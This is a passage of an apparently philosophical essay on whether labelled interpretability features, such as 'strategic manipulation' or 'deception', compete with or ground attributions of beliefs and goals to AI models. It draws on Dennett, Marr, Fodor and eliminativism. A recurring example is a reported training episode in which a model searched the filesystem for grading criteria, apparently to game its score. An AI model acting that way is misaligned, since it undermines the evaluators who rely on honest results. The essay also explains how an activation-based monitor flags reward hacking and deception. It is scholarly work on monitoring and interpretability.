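# Interpretability Features Labelled with Belief and Goal Concepts, and Whether They Compete with Goal Attribution

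## What a feature is, how it gets its label, and what goal attribution is

Mechanistic interpretability explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Researchers look for internal patterns, called features, that track some concept in the text a model is processing, and they give each feature a short label. Many labels name ordinary things, such as a country, a bridge or a London borough. Others, such as "deception", "guilt" or "desperation", are words people use to describe minds. People also explain AI models in an older, more familiar way, by attributing beliefs and goals to them. For example, an engineer might say that a model wanted a high score and thought nobody would check. How these two kinds of explanation relate is a problem in the philosophy of mind, and it has become a practical one because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now uses interpretability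 to investigate incidents of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, observes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time.

Both appear in an episode from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to a limited set of partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, describes how the model searched the filesystem during a task for anything related to scoring the results, and eventually found files that specified the grading criteria. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active during the search, which led an automated monitor to flag the transcript.

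Leaving the label aside, the researchers observed a model look for the grading criteria and find them. A student who looks for the marking scheme may be planning to cheat, or may only want to know what the examiner is asking for. The label makes readers more likely to interpret the model's behavior as cheating. Whether that reading is justified depends on what the researchers measured and how they chose the label's two words.

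To build the monitor, Anthropic began with a list of concepts, including reward hacking (getting a high score by means the task-setter did not intend), deception and distress, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find matching features. The researchers then sampled transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and recorded the highest level each feature reached in each transcript. They flagged transcripts with a reading in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A program based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the team discarded clusters in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invokes it. People reviewed the most worrying of what was left. Since the team had to discard some clusters this way, a high reading evidently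 does not distinguish a model that manipulates from one that writes about a manipulator, and the monitor had to use the surrounding text to tell them apart.

### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation and written h below. In a large model, this list has thousands of entries. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, or sometimes a single unit of the network, that researchers treat as representing one concept.

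The simplest way to find such a direction is to compare averages. Researchers collect texts in which a concept is present and texts in which it is absent, record the activations at one layer, and subtract:

v = mean(h, concept present) − mean(h, concept absent)

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied a variant of this method to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, twelve on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion. They averaged the activations within each story from the fiftieth token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then across all the stories for that emotion. They then subtracted the mean across emotions, rather than the mean of a separate set of neutral texts, so the "desperate" vector captures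 how desperate stories differ from emotional stories in general. Finally, they removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral transcripts, because influences unrelated to emotion had sometimes affected the readings.

Suppose a toy model has three numbers per activation, and its activations average (2, 1, 0) on texts about deception and (1, 1, 1) on neutral texts. Subtracting the neutral average from the deception average gives v = (1, 0, −1). To measure the feature in a new activation, a researcher projects it onto v by multiplying the matching entries, adding the products, and dividing by the length of v, which is √2. A new activation of (3, 1, 1) gives (3 − 1)/√2, or about 1.41. The average deception text also gives about 1.41, from (2 − 0)/√2, and the average neutral text gives zero. By this measure, the new text is as related to deception as the average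 deception text is.

The projection keeps only one number, so different activations can give the same reading. The activations (3, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) differ by (1, 0, 1), which is at right angles to v, so their readings are equal. One activation could come from a story about a con artist and the other from a real lie to a user. If the texts used to compute v were stories about deceivers, nothing in the procedure would ensure that v separates the two cases.

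A probe reaches a similar result by training: researchers fit a simple classifier to activations from texts with and without the concept until it can predict which kind a new activation comes from. (Sofroniew and colleagues also use the word for their emotion vectors when they project activations onto them.)

Both methods require someone to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that takes in h and learns to rebuild it as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

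h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a fixed bias, each dᵢ is one feature's direction, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token. The network learns to rebuild h accurately while keeping nearly every fᵢ at zero. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a 34-million-feature autoencoder for an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only around 100 features were active at a given time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting.

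In the toy model, let the bias be b = (1, 1, 1) and let the dictionary contain d₁ = (1, 0, −1) and d₂ = (1, 0, 1). Then (2, 1, 0) is b + d₁, and (3, 1, 1) is b + d₁ + d₂. The deception feature d₁ has the same strength in both vectors. They differ only in d₂, which might turn out to fire on fiction. A dictionary can therefore reveal information that a single direction discards, if training produced the relevant entry and someone inspects it. Anthropic's "strategic manipulation" feature is an entry in such a dictionary, trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

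Researchers disagree about whether they need learned dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron, one of the network's built-in units, adds a fixed vector to the activation in proportion to how strongly it fires. A neuron can therefore serve as a feature with no further training. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own mechanisms can be understood without untangling them first. If these papers are right, labels would attach to parts of the network itself rather than to dictionary entries, but would still need interpreting.

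So far all of this is reading. Steering intervenes, by adding a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·v

The number a sets how strongly the feature is added, and a negative value subtracts it. In the toy model, a = 1 turns the neutral average (1, 1, 1) into the deception average (2, 1, 0). In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then added emotion vectors while the model processed half of the activities, at half the typical size of an activation at that layer. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. A direction that accompanies a concept but doesn't influence what the model does next could pass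 every test based on projection, but it would fail this one.

### How researchers write the labels

To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most across a large body of text and calculate which tokens its direction makes more likely. For the "desperate" vector, Sofroniew and colleagues found that "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" become more likely, while "pleased" and "enjoying" become less likely. They also checked that their vectors respond to meaning and not only to wording. In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, they changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous amounts, and the emotion readings changed with it. The system card for Mythos Preview shows both top passages and promoted tokens for the "strategic manipulation" feature.

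The two ends correspond to two principles in philosophical theories of what mental states are about, which Chalmers calls information and use. A state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions on the information principle, and whatever it directs further processing and behaviour towards on the use principle. The principles can lead to different labels for the same unit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

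It also matters whether researchers started from the word or the feature. For Anthropic's monitor, they selected some features that matched concepts they had specified in advance, and added others that they noticed while analysing individual transcripts. A researcher who starts from a word picks the closest feature in the dictionary, which may still be a loose match. A researcher who starts from a feature has to summarize hundreds of passages in a phrase, and more than one phrase may fit. For example, "looking for an advantage" might cover many of the same passages as "strategic manipulation", but it would give a milder impression of a model that searches for grading files.

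### Predicting a system by its goals

Goal attribution means explaining or predicting what a system does by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. The standard account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer.

The physical stance means predicting the machine's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle this would yield every move, but the calculation is too large to carry out, and people mostly use the physical stance to explain breakdowns, such as a computer that doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in. The design stance means ignoring what the machine is made of, dividing it into functional parts and assuming that each part will do its job. Someone who knows the program can predict a move by following its instructions.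 The intentional stance means treating the machine as rational, working out the best move given its goals and information, and expecting that move. Dennett judged that the best chess computers of his day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine much like an intelligent human player.

Dennett thought we could use this strategy without first deciding whether the computer really has beliefs. The predictions are the same whether we call what we ascribe to it beliefs, information or "Intentional whatnots". Taking one stance also doesn't rule out another. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

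*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's later writing, quotes his recipe for making such predictions. The predictor decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs. Applied to the filesystem search, the recipe gives at least two candidates. The model may have wanted a high score and believed that the criteria were somewhere on the disk, or it may have wanted to do the task as the user intended and believed that the criteria would make the intention clearer. Searching is rational in both cases, but the predictions differ if the criteria conflict with the user's instructions. A model that wants a high score should fit its work to the criteria, while one that wants to do what the user intended should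 follow the user's instructions or point out the problem. An experimenter could stage such a conflict and learn a good deal without looking at activations. The "strategic manipulation" feature helps to decide between the candidates only if it tends to be active when a model is chasing a score and inactive when it is conscientiously checking what the user wants.

Describing a feature as a part with a job in the network takes the design stance. Labelling it "strategic manipulation" shifts to the intentional stance, because to manipulate someone is to act on them with a goal in mind. Much of the disagreement about labelled features is about whether the evidence supports that shift.

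The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a related scheme for studying vision. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he argued that the nervous system must be described at four "nearly independent" levels: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm, and the hardware. His later book *Vision* uses three levels, listed on Penguin Random House's page for the MIT Press edition as computational, algorithmic and hardware implementation. A pocket calculator, for example, adds (the computation) by carrying digits from column to column (the algorithm) in silicon (the hardware). Describing it as carrying digits is compatible with describing it as adding, because carrying digits is part of how it adds.

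Features fit best at Marr's algorithmic level. Goals are closer to the computational level, because a goal specifies what the activity is for. If that is right, a feature and a goal could both appear in a true account of the filesystem search, but they could also conflict. Suppose an engineer opened the calculator and found a table of stored answers that stopped at 100. The claim that the calculator adds would then be wrong for larger numbers, even if it had got every sum right so far.

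### Content, attitude and vehicle

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "feature", which researchers use both for a component of the model, such as a direction in activation space, and for what that component tracks, such as the Golden Gate Bridge (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). Philosophers call the component the vehicle, and they call what it represents the content. In the filesystem episode, the vehicle is one direction in a dictionary at one layer, and the content is strategic manipulation, if the label is accurate.

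Beliefs and goals also involve an attitude, the stance that a system takes towards a proposition. In an example from Williams and colleagues, believing that the house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire, although both involve the same proposition. Chalmers argues that this is why we cannot settle questions about safety from a list of active concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even when we know the whole proposition, the system might want it to be true, believe it, assign it some probability, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

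The label "strategic manipulation" names a concept without specifying a proposition or an attitude. During the search, the model may have intended to manipulate its own grading, or it may equally have registered that the search resembled manipulation and carried on for some other reason. Some labels may not even name a concept that the model represents. Chalmers gives the example of a "sycophancy" feature, which is active when a model flatters its user. A system can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy, so the label might describe a trait of the model rather than something it represents.

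Chalmers would like a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. In his illustration, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and so acquires the goal of making that move. A log of features for the filesystem search would contain "strategic manipulation" and a number, but no goals or judgements. Chalmers allowed that some features might encode attitudes, but he did not find it obvious from the published work that sparse autoencoders pick them out.

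It is also unclear whose attitude it would be. A chat model writes its replies as a character, the Assistant, and Sofroniew and colleagues compare the network to an author writing that character. Authors often represent a scheming character's plans without sharing them.

### Three views of the relation

Researchers already use internal evidence to attribute beliefs to models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train activation verbalizers, which are models that describe another model's activations in sentences. Their paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reports cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. That statement might be a loose summary of activations, a literal report of a belief in the network, or a correction to what an observer would have inferred from behaviour. The general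 question is whether labelled features compete with goal attribution, supply the states that make it true, or correct it where behaviour has misled people.

One view holds that mechanistic explanations replace talk of beliefs and goals, so once researchers know which computations produced the filesystem search, the claim that Mythos Preview wanted a better score adds nothing and may be false. Representationalism holds that having a belief or goal requires an internal state with the right content and causal role, so features could be the physical basis of beliefs and goals. Interpretationism holds that a system has a belief or goal if ascribing it explains the system's behaviour well. On this view, the model could have wanted a better score even if no single feature corresponded to the wanting.

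## The view that mechanism replaces belief and goal talk

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers misled themselves by giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott said the researcher should call it G0034 instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

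His complaint suggests an argument that labelled features compete with goal attribution. On this view, the computation explains everything the model does, and a label such as "deception" only makes it look as though researchers had found a deceiver inside the model. Without the label, there would be two separate explanations, one about numbers and one about a mind, and the measurements would support only the one about numbers.

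Phil Agre, another critic of the field, thought the practice was more than careless naming. In a 1997 passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post on McDermott's phrase, he described the practical purpose of AI as building systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary". He thought the vocabulary made his colleagues' methods seem more widely applicable than they were, though he did not think they were being dishonest. Anthropic's monitor is open to a similar worry. The team started from the word for some of its features, so the monitor's output was likely to read as a description of a mind whatever it found.

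### Renaming a feature

*Truly Part of You*, an essay on what it takes to really know something, quotes and extends a test proposed by McDermott. Programs of the period stored facts such as "happiness is a state of mind" by linking a node named HAPPINESS to a node named STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested renaming the second node G1073 and checking whether the programmer still admired the system. The essay's stricter version is to replace all the names and check whether anyone could work out the original ones. Nobody could for this program, because only the English word connected the node with happiness.

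Suppose researchers rename a feature labelled "deception" to "feature 4417". They can still list the passages that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely, or add it to the model's activations and record how the output changes. A monitor built on it will flag the same transcripts. If the feature affects which file the model opens next, they can explain that too.

Researchers who replace belief and goal talk with a number can no longer explain why anyone should worry about the flagged transcripts. The number gives no reason to expect that the model will deny having opened the file or behave similarly in a different task. Those expectations come from what people know about deceivers. A supporter of the replacement view would be glad to give them up, because each is a guess that someone should test separately.

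However, the labels are sometimes good guesses. Sofroniew and colleagues' "blissful" and "hostile" vectors shifted Claude's preferences in the directions their names suggest. The vectors would have the same effects if they were numbered instead of named, but nobody could have predicted from the numbers which vector would have which effect.

Features also do better than the HAPPINESS node on the stricter version of the test. A second researcher who saw only the top passages and promoted tokens for feature 4417 might well label it "deception" or something similar. But the label would describe what the passages have in common. If they are all stories about con artists, the researcher would choose the same label whether or not the model has ever deceived anyone. Passing the test is therefore some evidence about a feature's content, but almost none about whether the model intends to deceive.

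### The argument from distributed networks

McDermott left open the possibility that some program might earn the name UNDERSTAND. Eliminativists go further and hold that beliefs and desires do not exist, in people or in machines. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if neural networks of a certain kind turn out to be the right account of human memory, then nobody has beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes this as the most widely debated argument from neural networks to eliminativism.

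Their first premise is about common sense. People ordinarily assume that beliefs and desires have three properties, which Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity:

- Beliefs are separate. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
- Beliefs have meanings, and what they do depends on those meanings. People who believe that snow will delay the train, and learn that it is snowing, tend to conclude that the train will be late.
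- Beliefs and desires act individually. Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and either desire could take her to the office. Common sense allows that only the second one did so today, although the first was there all along.

The second premise is that some networks contain nothing with these properties. Ramsey and colleagues illustrated this with a small network, Network A, which they trained to judge whether sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network could generalize a little, correctly accepting "Cats have legs", which was not among the sixteen.

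Network A stores the information that dogs have fur, but not in any particular place. Each weight helps to encode many propositions, and each answer draws on many weights. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition "Dogs have fur" played a part in a given answer, though it does make sense to ask this about Alice's desire to send e-mail. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In an older kind of model, which stores each fact as a node with links, the added proposition could be located. Networks A and B differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the new belief.

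This would not be enough for eliminativism if beliefs exist and we had merely misdescribed them. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but not that the planets didn't exist. Lavoisier's chemistry, by contrast, contained nothing that could be identified as phlogiston. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that no general rule separates the two kinds of case and that telling them apart is a judgement call. They thought beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, because nothing in a network like A resembles beliefs closely enough.

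When applied to people, the argument depends on whether the brain works like Network A, which they did not claim to know. It has one less gap when applied to a language model, because the network is the system itself and not a theory of it. But it is still uncertain whether a large language model stores and uses information the way Network A does.

### Do features supply the missing separateness?

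Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that a network might encode propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed. They conceded that this was possible and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they saw no reason to expect one. Sparse autoencoders now provide some reason, because their dictionary entries are separate and often interpretable. Researchers can also steer with one entry at a time, so the question of whether that entry played a part has a clear meaning.

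These are the three properties on the list, but they belong to features for concepts, while the contents of beliefs and desires are whole propositions. After his nap, Henry still has the concepts of keys and refrigerators, but he has lost the belief that the keys are in the refrigerator. A dictionary with an entry for each concept could look the same before and after. There is some evidence of mechanisms that connect concepts. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe research that found that models link an entity to its attribute by adding a shared "binding ID" vector to the activations. This finding comes from specific tasks, so it is far from an inventory of what a model believes.

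Beliefs also last longer than activations. Ramsey and colleagues discussed a proposal to identify the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern that the sentence produces in Network A's hidden units. They replied that people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while hardly ever thinking about it, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. A feature's activation is just as brief, though the model's disposition to activate the feature on relevant text lasts. Ramsey and colleagues also rejected identifying beliefs with dispositions, because nobody can separate one disposition from another in a network like A. The brevity of activations matters less for goals that arise during a task. If Mythos Preview wanted to find the grading criteria, it needed to want this only during the search, and a feature could stay active for that long.

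Another doubt is that some of the separateness may come from the autoencoder's training rather than from the model it describes, though descriptions in terms of neurons are equally sparse, which makes this less likely.

The 1990 argument concerned networks whose internal states had no easy interpretation. Researchers can now interpret a good deal of what is inside a language model, so the argument in its original form fails for these models. But nobody has yet shown that a model has separate states for individual beliefs and goals, which the common-sense picture requires. A supporter of the replacement view can therefore still argue that models contain concepts but no attitudes such as beliefs and goals.

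### Parts and wholes

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised a different objection to mental labels. They criticized neuroscientists who write that the brain decides or that neurons have knowledge, and called this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. We learn to apply words such as "believe" and "decide" to creatures based on what they do and say. A neuron does none of the relevant things, so in their view the sentence "this neuron knows the answer" has no clear meaning and is neither true nor false.

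By this standard, nobody should write that a feature deceives or schemes. A researcher may still write that a feature responds to passages about deception, because a part of a system can do that. The objection does little to support the replacement view. If only the whole system can deceive, then a description of one feature and a claim that the model deceived someone are about different things, and it is hard to see how the description could replace the claim.

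Scientists often reply that they use such words in a technical sense. Calling a patch of cortex a map, for example, may mean only that neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the skin. Bennett and Hacker answered that researchers then draw conclusions that follow only from the ordinary sense. The same mistake is easy to make with a feature. Someone may define "deception" as a direction that separates two sets of texts, then infer that the model was hiding something.

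Dennett offered another reply in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007), a volume of exchanges with Bennett and Hacker. He agreed that it is a mistake to credit part of a brain with beliefs in the full sense. But he thought that crediting parts with simpler versions of belief is a good way to explain the whole, provided that each part does less than the whole does. For example, a unit that registers a mismatch between a draft answer and the facts could help explain how a model lies, because registering a mismatch is much simpler than lying. A unit that "decides to lie" would explain nothing, because it would already have the ability being explained.

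### Explaining minds away

Many people conclude that language models have no beliefs or goals on the grounds that a model only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices, which leaves nothing for a mind to explain. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) gives several examples, including Gary Marcus's comparison of language models to autocomplete, and uses Scott Aaronson's term "justaism" for such positions. The essay calls the inference the architectural redundancy argument, according to which a complete description of the algorithm makes any mental description superfluous.

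The problem with this view is that the same reasoning would apply to people. The essay applies Marr's levels to how people sense temperature. Scientists can describe how the body compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and can trace the nerves from the skin to the cortex, without showing that people don't feel cold.

Millière and Buckner call the claim that models only predict tokens a redescription fallacy, and they find two further mistakes in it. First, developers train chat models for other purposes after the initial training on prediction. Second, the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. For example, a model trained only to predict text may learn to translate between languages.

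The claim that a model "only predicts tokens" is also too general to compete with a particular goal attribution. It is equally true of a model that searches for grading criteria and one that never does, so it cannot explain the difference between them. A replacement view based on interpretability is much stronger than justaism because features can, at least in principle, explain such differences.

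The debunking arguments are partly right. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, some mental concepts are "deep", which means they apply only if the right kind of process is at work, while "shallow" ones don't have this requirement. For example, people with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet perform accurately on tasks such as mental rotation. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual sort of it, so the concept of imagery must include something about how a person does the task. The essay counts nausea, pain and emotion as deep concepts, and belief and desire as shallow ones.

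If this is right, findings about mechanism count against some labels more than others. Researchers might find that the process behind a "desperate" vector has too little in common with human desperation for the word to apply. The same finding would be much weaker evidence against the claim that the model wanted to pass a test, because wanting depends less on the details of the process.

### Libraries and new names

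So far the replacement view has relied on explanations that are either hard to use or too general. The psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed a more informative alternative, that language models are a cultural technology like the library or the printing press. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop a version they call bibliotechnism, in which models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

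Lederman and Mahowald defend the comparison between models and libraries against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because a causal chain connects it to an author who was referring to him, even if the page fell into the copier by accident. A program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words come from people who meant something by them and the program preserves the sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models do this on a larger scale. The models take in text that people can understand and reliably produce more of it, and they would produce gibberish if they had been trained on gibberish.

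Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If nobody had used it for him before, the reference cannot come from the training data. They also describe a task in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and then discusses them. The things named did not exist until the model drew them. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it, which a library does not have.

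A defender of the library might look for the intention in some human being, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

| Whose intention? | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who gave feedback in training | Models without this training seem able to do it too |
| The model's creators | A team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
| The person who wrote the prompt | The prompt might come from a random process |
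| The reader | Readers could also find meaning in marks made by the wind |

They consider the reader the most promising of the four, and have some sympathy with denying that the invented names refer to anything. They conclude only that new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by the philosopher Jessica Pepp that would weaken even this conclusion. A model might have a more basic capacity to keep a particular object in mind, and this could be enough for a new name to refer even if the model has no intention in the full sense.

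Interpretability could show whether a model internally connects the name "Marion Starlight" with Robespierre. If features for Robespierre were active whenever the model wrote the name, and suppressing them changed the facts it went on to give, the model would have such a connection, which a photocopier lacks. The connection would fit Pepp's proposal, but it would not by itself amount to an intention.

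### When two explanations compete

The main reply to the replacement view is that two explanations compete only if they answer the same question. Ramsey and colleagues accepted a version of this reply. They aimed their argument only at networks that researchers offer as psychological theories, not at networks that merely show how the brain might carry out a psychological process. A network in the second role would threaten beliefs no more than quantum mechanics does.

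In the earlier example of the search for the grading criteria, an engineer may want to know how the activations at one layer led to a particular command. An answer in terms of features could be complete without mentioning a goal. The engineer may also want to know whether the model would have searched if the user had supplied the criteria at the start. From "It wanted to know how its work would be scored", the engineer can quickly conclude that it probably would not have. A full list of activations from the original run doesn't answer this question unless someone also runs the model again with the criteria supplied or works out what would have changed.

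Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue that it is easier to predict whether a friend will buy coffee from the friend's desires than from atomic physics, and they expected interpretability to resemble physics in this respect. Labelled features have made interpretability easier to use than they expected, since a monitor can now report a word and a number. But most of that ease comes from the word, because a reader who sees "deception" has some idea what to look for next, which "feature 4417" would not provide. Anyone who wants mechanism to replace goal talk has to give up the labels too, and then find another way to make predictions as quickly and accurately.

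Sometimes the questions coincide, and then the mechanistic answer can replace the one about beliefs or goals. A person who talked for an hour with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might think that it had beliefs. Treating it as a lookup table, as Lederman and Mahowald do, predicts its replies better and also predicts its mistakes. A mechanism can also settle a question about motives. People ordinarily assume that there is usually a fact about which of Alice's desires took her to the office, and an engineer who asks whether Mythos Preview searched in order to raise its score is asking for a fact of that kind. Suppose the model turned out to list every directory at the start of every task, through a mechanism that runs the same way whether or not anyone will grade the work. The claim that it searched because it wanted a higher score would then be false, however well that claim had fitted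 the transcript.

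## The view that features are the physical basis of beliefs and goals

Finding a mechanism that lists every directory before every task would show that Mythos Preview searched for some reason other than wanting a higher score. Other findings could show that it did search because it wanted one. Suppose researchers found an internal state that represents a high score, becomes active when someone is going to grade the work, and leads the model to look for the grading criteria, and that the model stopped searching when they suppressed this state. A representationalist would say that they had found the model's desire for a high score, and that an engineer who had attributed this desire to the model after reading the transcript was right.

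On this view, features do not compete with goal attribution, because they make some attributions true and others false. The view owes most to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking is computation on internal symbols. On his account, a person who believes that it is raining has a symbol that means "it is raining" and uses it as a belief. Together with a desire to stay dry, for example, it leads them to take an umbrella. A person who hopes that it is raining has the same symbol but uses it differently.

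Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take two conditions from Fodor. A representation must have causal powers, and it must affect behaviour in ways that fit ordinary reasoning. A state that carried the information that it was raining and made people sneeze would meet the first condition but not the second. Neither condition requires the symbols to look like sentences. Chalmers argues that a neural network can have beliefs and goals even if nobody explicitly built them in, so a direction in activation space could play the same role as one of Fodor's symbols.

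Representationalists also have a reason to distrust behaviour on its own. Researchers at Microsoft gave GPT-4 tasks modelled on tests of human intelligence and concluded that it showed early signs of general intelligence. Grzankowski (2024) objects in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* that such tests work for children because we already know that a child's brain resembles an adult's. We don't know this about a language model, which was also trained on much of the internet. He compares relying on these tests to being fooled by Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reading cues from the people around it. However, the psychologist who exposed Hans did so by changing who asked the questions and what the horse could see. The case therefore shows that the process behind the behaviour matters, but not that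 we always have to look inside to discover it.

### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers calls the research programme that would put this view into practice propositional interpretability. It interprets a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Knowing which concepts are active would not be enough to identify these attitudes. If a bank's loan-screening model has active features for a demographic group, for loans and for refusal, it might believe that lenders often refuse loans to this group, or it might have the goal of refusing loans to the group.

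Researchers have made some progress from detecting concepts to detecting propositions. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that first detects names and countries in a model's activations, then detects which name the model has bound to which country. It can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, whereas a list of concepts would contain only "Greg" and "Italy". The method works only for kinds of proposition that researchers choose in advance.

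Attitudes are harder to identify, and goals are harder than beliefs. To train a probe for a belief-like state, researchers can label each example by whether the proposition is true and assume the model is usually right about it. They have no such labels for goals unless they already know the model's goals.

For the filesystem search, Chalmers's thought log might list the goal of scoring highly, a judgement with a confidence of 0.7 that the criteria were on the disk, and then the goal of finding them. Chalmers also suggests extending the log with reason logging, which would show that the first two entries led to the third, and mechanism logging, which would identify the parts of the network responsible for each entry.

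The task resembles a puzzle that the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis did not think anyone could do this in real life, because nobody has all the physical facts about a person. Researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a language model, but they lack a complete theory for inferring attitudes from those facts.

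A log would also have to leave out some beliefs, because someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that Paris is the capital of France or pigs can fly, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests that a log could be limited to occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, such as a judgement someone is now making about which country has won more medals. Dispositional attitudes are usually inactive, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights.

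This distinction answers part of Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument that activations are too brief to be beliefs. A model's lasting belief that kangaroos are marsupials would be in its weights, and the activation would be the model judging that they are. There is some evidence that researchers can find such beliefs. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, they found a middle layer that was important for GPT-J's recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and modified it so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would probably make that connection, so the researchers changed at best a patchy belief.

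The missing dispositional attitudes could be the ones that matter for safety. A model might be disposed to look for grading criteria whenever someone will grade its work. If nobody is grading the current task, a log of occurrent attitudes would contain no sign of that disposition.

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, raises a deeper objection. If an agent's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organization, several incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well. A log of those attitudes would then depend on choices made by whoever built the logger. A representationalist can reply that the agent's internal states settle which attitudes it has. If a state that represents a high score caused the search, then a log that lists only a desire to help the user is wrong, even if that desire would make the search look reasonable.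 This reply works only if there is some way to tell that an internal state is a desire or a belief.

### Four conditions for a belief

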